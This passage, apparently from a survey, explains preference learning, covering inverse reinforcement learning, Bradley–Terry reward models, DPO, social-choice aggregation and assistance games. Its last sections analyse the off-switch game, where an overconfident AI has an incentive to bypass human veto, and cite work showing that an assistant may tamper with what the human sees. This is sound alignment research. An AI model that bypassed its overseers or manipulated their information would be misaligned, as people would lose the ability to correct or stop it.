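Errors about the environment have a similar effect. Suppose Ann orders pears from a shop that sends pears half the time and apples the other half, and her other orders don't show which fruit she prefers. A reward of 2 for pears and 0 for apples gives the order an average value of 1, and so does the reverse. If Ann switches to a shop that always sends pears, the order is worth 2 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

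Skalse and Abate prove that no error about the discount factor or the environment is small enough to be safe in all cases, except in environments where actions make no difference. Even a tiny error of either kind can produce a distance of about 0.5 on their measure of the distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1. Two reward functions that far apart have almost nothing in common.

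These are worst cases, and they can require very large rewards. An algorithm that favours small numbers would give Ann's café a reward of 2, but this would reflect the designer's preference for small numbers and nothing in Ann's behaviour. Ann also doesn't discount by a constant factor, because she counts everything that isn't immediate at half its value, whether it comes in an hour or a week. All three standard models use a constant factor, so they are always somewhat wrong about her.

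A good fit also doesn't show that the model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) observes that any policy that gives every action some chance fits the entropy model for some reward function. Rawat and Rust give the example r(s, a) = log π(a | s), which always works when α = 1. Like the greedy planner's R_π, this function rewards Ann for whatever she tends to do. It also implies that she would do the same in any other environment, so an assistant that relied on it would expect her to keep ordering from a shop that has closed.

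Watching Ann in different environments helps if the model of her is correct. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments can determine the rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. But the observer also has to know what Ann believes about those effects. Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities, but Ann's did not when she bought a cake she wrongly thought was sugar-free. Researchers can sometimes assume the rewards and infer the beliefs instead. In a study of professional tennis players that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that servers want to win the game and inferred their beliefs about their serves. This works because hardly anyone would dispute the assumed reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the general case,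 in which behaviour only partly determines an agent's whole model of the world.

### Putting mistakes into the model

Owain Evans and colleagues added known biases to the model of the person, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overweight the present, and then inferred the biases and preferences together. This method could reveal that Ann halves the value of anything that isn't immediate. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred rewards, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

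But the data don't show that the halving is a bias, because the model predicts the same purchases whether the designer puts the halving into Ann's planner or her reward function. If it is in the planner, then in Read and van Leeuwen's example fruit is really worth 25 + 200 = 225 to her and cake 100 + 100 = 200, and the assistant should keep cake away from her. If it is in the reward function, cake is worth more to her at the counter, and the assistant should hand it over. The list of biases is the normative assumption here, and whoever writes it decides which of Ann's tendencies the assistant will try to correct.

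Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of writing it by hand. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, which assumed that people are close to noisily rational and that an algorithm can learn the planner from examples in which it is told the rewards. The second assumption requires someone to know what Ann wants in the examples before the method can find out what she wants elsewhere. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues also ran into significant practical difficulties. Most such methods are also limited because they treat a person's policy as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) addresses the case of someone who is still learning, as Ann would be if she had just moved to a town with unfamiliar shops.

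*Resource-rational* models try to derive people's mistakes from the single principle that they do as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention. A designer using such a model treats deviations explained by these limits as errors, and whatever is left as preference. Armstrong and Mindermann raise two objections. First, working out which computations are optimal for a person seems extremely difficult in practice. Second, explaining a bias as optimal in our ancestors' environments requires assuming that people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not. For example, a fondness for sugar may have kept Ann's ancestors alive, but that doesn't mean she wants cake every afternoon.

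### An experiment with limited foresight

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested one of these limits on human data. In one task, 52 people crossed a busy simulated road, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead learned a single reward function together with four policies that add up rewards over different numbers of steps (2, 3, 5 and 10 in the crossing task). Each policy uses a rough estimate of the rewards after those steps. A further component mixes the four policies according to the situation.

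The table shows how often the person took the action that each method predicted as most likely, in episodes held out from training.

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's actions, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| A simple rule based on the time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight clearly improved on standard IRL, but plain copying predicted people's actions better than either method. An assistant that only has to predict Ann's next order would not need to infer a reward function.

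The new planner changed the inferred rewards very little. The rewards from the two IRL methods had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task, almost as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the new method (about 0.80 and 0.87). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better description of how people plan.

Still, the inferred rewards did not just copy behaviour, as R_π would. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten kinds of situation, by part of the road and distance to the nearest car. The inferred rewards favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten, although people more often waited in six of them. On this account, people want to get across, and they wait because of what they foresee. The account depends on the experiment's normative assumption that a person wants the same thing however many steps she looks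 ahead. Someone could equally assume that people simply dislike standing near moving cars, and put the waiting into the reward function.

Other evidence that confirmed how far ahead people look would at least support the planner half of the pair. Kim and colleagues compared their estimates with questionnaire scores. In the crossing task, more anxious people varied their foresight less, with a correlation of −0.30, but this weakened to −0.23 after the researchers adjusted for people's task scores, and could then easily be due to chance. In the overtaking task, people with higher scores for impulsive action changed their foresight more when there was a car ahead, with a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment. However, repeated training runs gave inconsistent estimates of how much each driver's foresight changed. A stronger test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would be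 to put people under time pressure and see whether the estimates fall.

### Looking inside the head

Kim and colleagues also propose recording activity in brain regions involved in planning. Armstrong and Mindermann had explored a more ambitious version of this idea in a thought experiment about poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding and letting him take the money, she calls, which means the better hand wins.

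Alice may have called Bob's bet because she wants the money and thinks his cards are probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. We could distinguish them by looking at the procedure in her head. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if the chance is above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if the chance is below one half.

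In the thought experiment, the procedures are short programs with helpful variable names. A brain has no such labels, so researchers would have to establish which activity stands for "chance of winning", much as the assistant had to find out which of its internal variables corresponds to Ann's word "ripe". Even if they found the activity that makes Ann reach for cake, they would still have to decide whether it represents what she wants or a craving that interferes with it. Brain data can rule out some pairs of planner and reward that are consistent with behaviour, but calling any signal a preference still requires a normative assumption.

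### Asking people what counts as a mistake

People judge each other's mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. If Ann's friends all say that she wants to eat well and is bad at resisting cake, they can't have learned this from her behaviour and a taste for simplicity alone. They must share normative assumptions, and a machine could try to learn these from their judgements. (Armstrong later turned the search for such assumptions into a research agenda.)

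This lets people inspect the normative assumption, but the designer has to decide whose judgements count and when to ask for them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In a study of the Allais problem, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. People's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions, and people tend to overlook their own biases. Training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs raises the same issue, because a comparison is also a judgement that can be mistaken.

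Ann's own opinion may not settle which of her choices was the mistake, because it may change between Sunday and Tuesday. When she orders fruit on Sunday, she may call last Tuesday's cake a lapse, but at the counter on Tuesday she may say that Sunday's order was too strict. The assistant needs a further assumption to choose between these judgements.

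## Learning a reward function from people's comparisons

Companies that train language models usually ask people, called annotators, which of two answers to the same question is better, rather than inferring rewards from what people do. They use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a neural network that gives each answer a numerical score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method is appealing because people recognise good behaviour far more easily than they can define it. But inferring rewards from comparisons, as from purchases, requires an assumption about how people choose.

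### From choices to numbers

Nearly all of this work assumes the *Bradley–Terry model*, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability that an annotator prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ for a question x depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

For a choice between two options, this is the Boltzmann model from inverse reinforcement learning with β = 1. If two answers have the same reward, annotators choose each one half of the time. If the rewards differ by 1, annotators choose the answer with the higher reward 73 percent of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88 percent of the time.

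To fit the rewards, designers minimise a loss that adds up

log(1 + exp(−[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)]))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one she rejected. With a difference of 1, a choice that agrees with the rewards adds 0.31 to the loss and a choice that contradicts them adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the first answer, the total is lowest when its reward is about 1 higher. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so designers have to limit the rewards in some other way.

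Adding 5 to the reward of every answer doesn't change the differences between rewards, so it doesn't change the predictions. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. The predictions stay the same even if the added constant differs from question to question, so the comparisons don't show whether a good answer about snacks is worth more than a good answer about mortgages.

The size of a difference in reward also measures how reliably people choose one answer over another, not how much better that answer is. If nine in ten annotators reject an answer because of a spelling mistake, the mistake lowers the answer's reward by log 9 ≈ 2.2. If only six in ten reject an answer with a dangerous error, because the others miss it, the error lowers the reward by log 1.5 ≈ 0.4.

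### The same assumption without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the derivation, which takes four steps:

1. Ordinary training looks for the policy π that maximises E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_ref). Here π_ref is the language model before this training, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises π for moving away from it.
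2. The best policy is π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = λ log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + λ log Z(x).
4. The term λ log Z(x) is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels from the difference. The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(λ log[π*(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − λ log[π*(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)]).

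This formula contains only policies, so designers can fit the language model directly to the annotators' choices. Z(x) cancels only because the Bradley–Terry model depends just on the difference between two responses' rewards. DPO therefore doesn't need a separate reward model, but it still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The penalty λ determines how much of the annotators' disagreement the trained model preserves. Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 60 percent of annotators prefer the first, which implies a reward difference of 0.41. With λ = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60 percent of the time. With λ = 0.1, the odds of the first answer rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, so the model gives it 98 percent of the time.

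### When the choices don't fit

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the actual choice rates and identifies when rewards can reproduce them. They can if and only if each answer y can be assigned a positive number h(y) such that the odds of choosing y₁ over y₂ are h(y₁)/h(y₂). The odds must therefore multiply, so if annotators favour cake over fruit 2 to 1 and fruit over yoghurt 3 to 1, they must favour cake over yoghurt 6 to 1.

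Designers can guarantee this by producing the comparisons themselves, with one program that writes good answers and another that independently writes bad ones. The fitted reward for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good program's probability of writing it and the bad program's. This reward measures which program's output an answer resembles, so its quality depends on the designer's choice of programs.

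If the odds don't multiply, the fit still returns rewards. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice rates, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each pair, weighted by how often annotators compare that pair. Suppose annotators favour cake over fruit, fruit over yoghurt and yoghurt over cake, each by 2 to 1. If they compare all three pairs equally often, all three snacks get the same reward, and the model predicts even odds for every pair. If they mostly compare cake with fruit, cake gets a higher reward than fruit, even though the annotators' tastes haven't changed.

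### Judging a sequence of actions

An answer to a question is a single step, whereas an assistant that runs errands takes many. Researchers who train such systems show annotators two short clips of behaviour, and most assume that people judge a clip by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by *regret* instead, which is how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best ones available. When chance plays no part,

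regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)],

where V*(s) is the most reward one could still collect from state s.

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in the other two steps away. The rewards in each clip sum to −2, so under the usual assumption annotators choose between the clips at random. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second, so under the regret model they choose the first.

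Knox and colleagues tested this with a van on a grid of roads, coins, roadblocks and sheep. They taught people the rewards as sums of money. After removing those who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. On preferences held out from fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model typically gave a probability of 57 percent to the choice a person actually made, and the summed-reward model 54 percent. The difference is real but small, and neither model predicts people's choices well.

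The choice of model mattered more for learning. With small samples of preferences, the regret model more often produced rewards that led to near-perfect driving, while with large samples both models always did. But the researchers had collected some of the data purely to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, the rewards it learned led to worse driving than moving the van at random.

Part of the reason is that comparisons don't determine the constant added to every reward. This is harmless when every answer is one step, but it can matter in longer tasks. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the van arrives. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best plan is never to arrive. Summed rewards for clips of equal length predict the same choices before and after this change, but regret predicts different ones because the change alters which actions are best. Knox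 and colleagues prove that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify the right set of best policies, and that preferences based on summed reward sometimes do not.

The regret model assumes that annotators can recognise the best action, which they often can't in an unfamiliar task. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this requires them to know how the environment works, and proposes a compromise between the two models. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) models people as adding the rewards in a clip to their own estimate, which may be wrong, of what the final state is worth.

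The grid also involved no chance, so its data can't show whether people were judging decisions or outcomes. If somebody buys a lottery ticket and wins, a person who judges outcomes approves, but a person who judges decisions by regret still thinks buying the ticket was a mistake.

Annotators may not have a fixed way of comparing options. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that people trained in either of two preference models followed it closely, and that rewording the question alone shifted people's choices in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer followed one of the models, perhaps because they were tired. A designer's choice of question can therefore change the preferences people report, even if what they want stays the same.

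This dispute makes little difference for most language models. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), the two models of preference agree when both clips start in the same state and run to the end without any chance events, as two complete answers to one question do. The dispute matters when annotators judge excerpts from an agent's long task.

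### Adding up the utilities of several people

A reward model usually combines the choices of many annotators, so its rewards belong to no one in particular. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about what a group's utility function must look like. It assumes that

- each member's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern,
- the group's ranking of the same lotteries obeys them too, and
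- if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The group's utility function W must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c

The third assumption means that W can depend only on the members' utilities. Because W and those utilities all average over chance in the same way, W must be a weighted sum of them. If the group also prefers any option that at least one member prefers and nobody opposes, all the weights can be positive.

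The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second assumption. Suppose there is one slice of cake for Ann and Ben. If the two count equally, giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it have the same weighted sum, but many people think the coin toss is fairer. A group that prefers the coin toss violates independence. The theorem also assumes that everybody accepts the same probabilities. People who disagree about how reliable a shop is may agree to order from it for incompatible reasons.

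Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. To set them, we have to compare how much getting cake instead of nothing matters to Ann and to Ben, but each person's utility scale is arbitrary. A common convention assigns 0 to everyone's worst option and 1 to their best. This treats someone who mildly prefers cake as having as much at stake as someone with a nut allergy.

Combining people's rankings requires no common scale, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method can meet four conditions at once when there are three or more options. The method must produce a complete and transitive group ranking from any collection of individual rankings. It must rank one option above another whenever everyone does, and it must rank any two options only by how people rank those two. Finally, it must not let any single person dictate the result.

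Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that one can challenge such impossibility theorems by assuming that utilities are comparable between people. That assumption brings back the problem of Harsanyi's weights.

### Three snacks and a voting rule

Suppose annotators compare three answers to a user who wants an afternoon snack. One recommends cake, one fruit and one yoghurt. Sixty percent of annotators rank cake first, fruit second and yoghurt last. The other 40 percent have to watch their blood sugar and rank fruit first, yoghurt second and cake last. The table shows how often each answer wins.

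| Answer | Against cake | Against fruit | Against yoghurt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fruit | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Yoghurt | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Cake beats each of its rivals 60 percent of the time. But if annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are about 1.55 for fruit, 1.24 for cake and 0 for yoghurt. The reward model predicts that fruit beats cake 58 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent, and a language model trained on these rewards will favour fruit.

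Ranking options by their average win rate is the *Borda rule*, after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections in the eighteenth century. A Bradley–Terry fit always produces the Borda order if each answer's reward can take any value. At the lowest loss, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average. For fruit, the predictions are 0.58 against cake and 0.82 against yoghurt, which average 0.7. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the actual averages.

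Without the yoghurt answer, cake would come first instead of fruit, although nobody would have changed their mind about cake and fruit. The rule therefore breaks Arrow's condition that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. The result also depends on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compare cake with fruit more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, cake gets a higher reward than fruit.

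Near-duplicates have a similar effect, and language models produce many of them. Suppose the sample contains four differently worded recommendations of cake, and annotators are evenly split between any two of them. Each then has an average win rate of 0.54, and fruit's win rate falls to 0.52. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix by Ariel Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The designer still has to decide which answers count as close.

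Annotators can also gain by lying. If the cake lovers claim to prefer yoghurt to fruit, fruit's average drops to 0.4 and cake wins.

Some people defend the Borda rule, and fruit is a reasonable compromise here, since nobody ranks it last. Critics reply that the rule favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate. The rule does respect unanimity, so fruit will always beat yoghurt, because everyone prefers it. Real reward models may not respect unanimity, because their scores for different answers can't be set independently. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second.

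### What the comparisons leave out

An annotator's choices are affected by information that the reward model never receives, such as whether she has to watch her blood sugar. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this information *hidden context*. It also includes her mood, her mistakes and how she reads the instructions. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. The chatbot therefore learns to leave the grants out. This saves most customers a little reading, but the others may miss their chance to go to college.

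Comparisons don't capture how strongly a person prefers an answer because they record only the order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda rule in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with its rank among all the answers she might see. Her top answer therefore counts the same whether it is slightly better than the rest or changes her life.

The snack case shows why more data would not help. Suppose each person's favorite snack is worth 1 to them and their least favorite is worth 0, and fruit is worth v to the cake lovers. The average utility of cake is then 0.6, and that of fruit is 0.6v + 0.4. Fruit is better on average if v is above one third and worse if v is below it, but the cake lovers make the same choices either way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even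 with unlimited data.

Pairwise comparisons may also fail to show which types of annotator exist. Suppose half of one group ranks cake first, fruit second and yoghurt third, and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second group, half ranks cake first, yoghurt second and fruit third, and the other half ranks those in reverse. Everyone's second choice is fruit in the first group and yoghurt in the second, but every pair splits 50 to 50 in both groups, so their anonymous comparisons are identical. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the types of annotator in general, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

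Recording who made each comparison can also help. If one person compares fruit with both cake and yoghurt, fruit wins exactly once if she is in the first group, and either twice or not at all if she is in the second. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types, under some conditions on the structure of preferences. How long a person takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

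Siththaranjan and colleagues try to detect hidden context without asking people any extra questions. Their reward model gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version describes this range with a mean and a variance, using the formula that Mazeika and colleagues later fitted to language models' choices. They tested the method on data from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. When the model learned from only one kind of comparison, the answers explained 89 percent (helpful) or 77 percent (harmless) of the variation in utility. When it learned from both kinds without labels to tell them apart, the share fell to 53 percent, which indicated that hidden context had affected the choices.

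They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25 percent of these prompts. The new model did so for 13 percent when it judged each answer by the bottom of its range, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 68 to 66 percent. The gain came from this cautious scoring, since without it the new model made the error for 32 percent of the prompts. Cautious scoring also penalizes any answer that divides people, including a correct answer that some annotators wrongly reject.

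### Other ways to settle the disagreement

Designers can combine the same comparisons differently. In the snack case, their choice of method decides what the assistant recommends.

| Method | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry fit to all choices, with pairs sampled evenly | fruit |
| Bradley–Terry fit to the majority's verdict on each pair | cake |
| Nash learning | cake |
| Population-proportional method | cake 60% of the time, fruit 40% |

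The second row shows what happens when developers treat disagreement as noise and keep only the majority's verdict on each pair, as many do. This looks like data cleaning, but it reverses the result. Cake now wins both of its contests, fruit wins one and yoghurt wins none.

*Nash learning from human feedback* does without rewards. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model to predict which of two answers a randomly chosen person would prefer. They then look for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

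π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

Always recommending cake solves this in the snack case, because no other policy beats it more than half the time. Yoghurt doesn't affect the result.

The method differs most from a reward model when majority votes form a cycle, with answer A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Munos and colleagues show how three types of people can produce such a cycle when each type has one firm preference and is otherwise indifferent. If the types are equally common, the Nash policy gives each answer a third of the time. If one type becomes slightly rarer, these probabilities shift slightly, whereas a policy that maximises a fitted reward switches entirely to one answer.

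Nash learning also limits how far average utility can fall below the best possible. Paul Gölz and colleagues, whose result Halpern and colleagues report, study the ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average that a method achieves. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each annotator makes one comparison according to her own Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably annotators pick what is better for them. When η is large, the ratio for Nash learning is at most about η/2, and no method that uses such data can guarantee a smaller one. For Bradley–Terry rewards, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

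That guarantee concerns the worst-case population, which may differ from the actual one. In the snack case, if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 1, recommending cake gives an average utility of 0.6, when fruit might have given almost 1. Recommending fruit gives at least 0.4, when cake would have given 0.6. Cake therefore risks the larger proportional loss. Nash learning also gives the 40 percent their worst snack every time, and would do the same if they were 49 percent.

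Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the share of each answer to reflect the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks fruit first prefers it to cake, so the share can't exceed fruit's win rate against cake, which is 0.4. In general, an answer's lowest win rate is an upper limit uᵢ, and the method gives answer i with probability

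π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M).

The limits are 0.6 for cake, 0.4 for fruit and 0 for yoghurt. They add up to 1, so here the method reproduces the true shares exactly. It is less accurate in the two groups where every pair splits evenly. There, all three limits are 0.5, so each snack gets a third, including the one that nobody ranks first.

The researchers compared the methods on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. To measure proportionality, they divided each film's probability of being recommended by the share of people who ranked it first, and reported the lowest ratio.

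| Method | Win rate against a random film | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards | 0.778 | 0 |
| Nash learning | 0.771 | 0 |
| Population-proportional | 0.599 | 0.487 |

The win rate favours Bradley–Terry rewards by construction, because the Borda winner is the option that does best against a random opponent. Groups gained less from misreporting their preferences under the alternatives. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film by 0.061 on average with Bradley–Terry rewards, by 0.012 with Nash learning, and by less than 0.001 with a version of the proportional method that leans slightly towards majority favourites.

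The results were less clear for a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On invented questions about favourite colours, the proportional method raised proportionality from 0 under DPO to 0.09, but lowered the win rate against the original model from 0.86 to 0.62. For ordinary prompts, GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons, simulating people who disagreed over style or the level of expertise. Proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on the style prompts, while the win rate stayed at about 0.84, but it hardly changed on the expertise prompts.

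Proportional answers have a drawback that these measures do not capture. The method draws an answer at random without knowing who is asking, so someone who wants cake is recommended fruit 40 percent of the time, and someone who should avoid cake is recommended it 60 percent of the time. The method counts only first choices, so it ignores that the cake lovers may be almost as happy with fruit. If the 40 percent are mistaken about a fact, it repeats their mistake 40 percent of the time. Kim, Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can both guarantee proportionality and always choose an option that beats every rival.

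An assistant that knew which group Ann belonged to would not have to compromise over her snack. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a separate reward function for each user from a few comparisons, treating each function as a mixture of components shared by all users. They warn that such personalisation may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation also can't determine how a model should treat requests that affect other people, because one rule has to apply to everyone. Some philosophers think people should negotiate such rules rather than have them computed from comparisons.

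## Acting on preferences that are uncertain or can change

The assistant has to order groceries before it is sure what Ann wants, however much it learns from her purchases and comparisons. Suppose she asks for "something sweet" for tomorrow. The assistant thinks she means cake with probability 0.6 and fruit with probability 0.4. The right delivery has a value of 10 to her, and the wrong one has a value of 0. A system that treats its current estimate of her rewards as final will order cake, which has an expected value of 6. A system that treats her rewards as something it can still learn about has a reason to ask her first. Her answer would let it deliver the right item, which raises the expected value by 4, minus the burden of interrupting her.

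### One reward function for two players

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) builds this idea into the machine's goal. It describes a game between a human and a machine, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. The game extends a Markov decision process to two players, who both act at every step. A parameter θ describes the human's preferences, and both players receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on θ, the state s and their actions a_H and a_R. The human knows θ, but the machine starts with only a prior probability for each θ. A solution is a pair of policies that earns the highest expected reward.

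In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine first works out Ann's rewards and then maximises them. If it adopted her rewards as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself in the morning because she does. In the game, its goal from the start is for Ann to get what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes she behaves as she would if no machine were learning from her. In the game, she gets more reward when the machine learns what she wants, so she has a reason to teach it.

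An example with paperclips and staples shows the value of teaching. The human makes two items, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. Seeing this, a machine that assumed she was working alone, and began with every θ equally likely, would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the machine infers that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

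Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best policies need to depend only on the current state and the machine's beliefs about θ. This makes assistance games easier to solve than most games between players who know different things, but exact solutions can still be computed only for small cases.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine's decision about whether to go ahead with an action. Suppose the assistant is considering moving all of Ann's orders to a new supplier. The move would be worth 4 to her with probability 0.6 and −5 with probability 0.4. Ann knows which value is correct, but the assistant doesn't. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for Ann to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

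| The assistant | If the move is good | If the move is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| acts at once | 4 | −5 | 0.4 |
| switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waits for Ann, who never errs | 4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| waits for Ann, who errs with probability e | 4(1 − e) | −5e | 2.4 − 4.4e |

If Ann never errs, waiting beats acting by 2.0, which is the average loss that her veto prevents. In general, for an act of uncertain utility U, waiting beats the better of the two alternatives by

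min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to it being bad. The machine keeps its off switch because Ann's choice gives it information about U. It would have no such reason to keep a switch that lightning might trip at random, since that would give it no information about U.

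If Ann errs with probability e, then e must be below about 0.45 for waiting to be better than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs less when more is at stake and allows an act of utility U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 2, Ann would stop a good move 12 percent of the time and allow a bad one 8 percent of the time, and waiting would be worth 1.96.

Certainty removes the incentive to wait. If the assistant were sure that the move is worth 4, waiting would be worth 4(1 − e), so even a tiny chance that she errs would be a reason to bypass her. This is sometimes sensible, since a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine that is wrongly certain would have the same incentive to bypass people. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) therefore warns against building AI systems on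 learned models that do not account for their own uncertainty.

The game also assumes that waiting does not lower Ann's payoff and that she knows everything the machine knows. In the example, acting at once would be better if the delay lowered her payoff by more than 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about knowledge. In its example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. Her assistant knows only whether the code it has obtained is the older or newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are as follows.

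| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human should allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They average more, (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if the assistant runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code. So the best assistant sometimes bypasses a human who makes no mistakes. If it could tell her which code it has, she could safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues prove that a partial improvement, either giving the human more information or letting the two exchange short messages, can make the best assistant defer less. They also cite work by Scott Emmons and others in which an assistant that shares the human's rewards has a reason to tamper with what she sees.

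### A machine that is wrong about Ann

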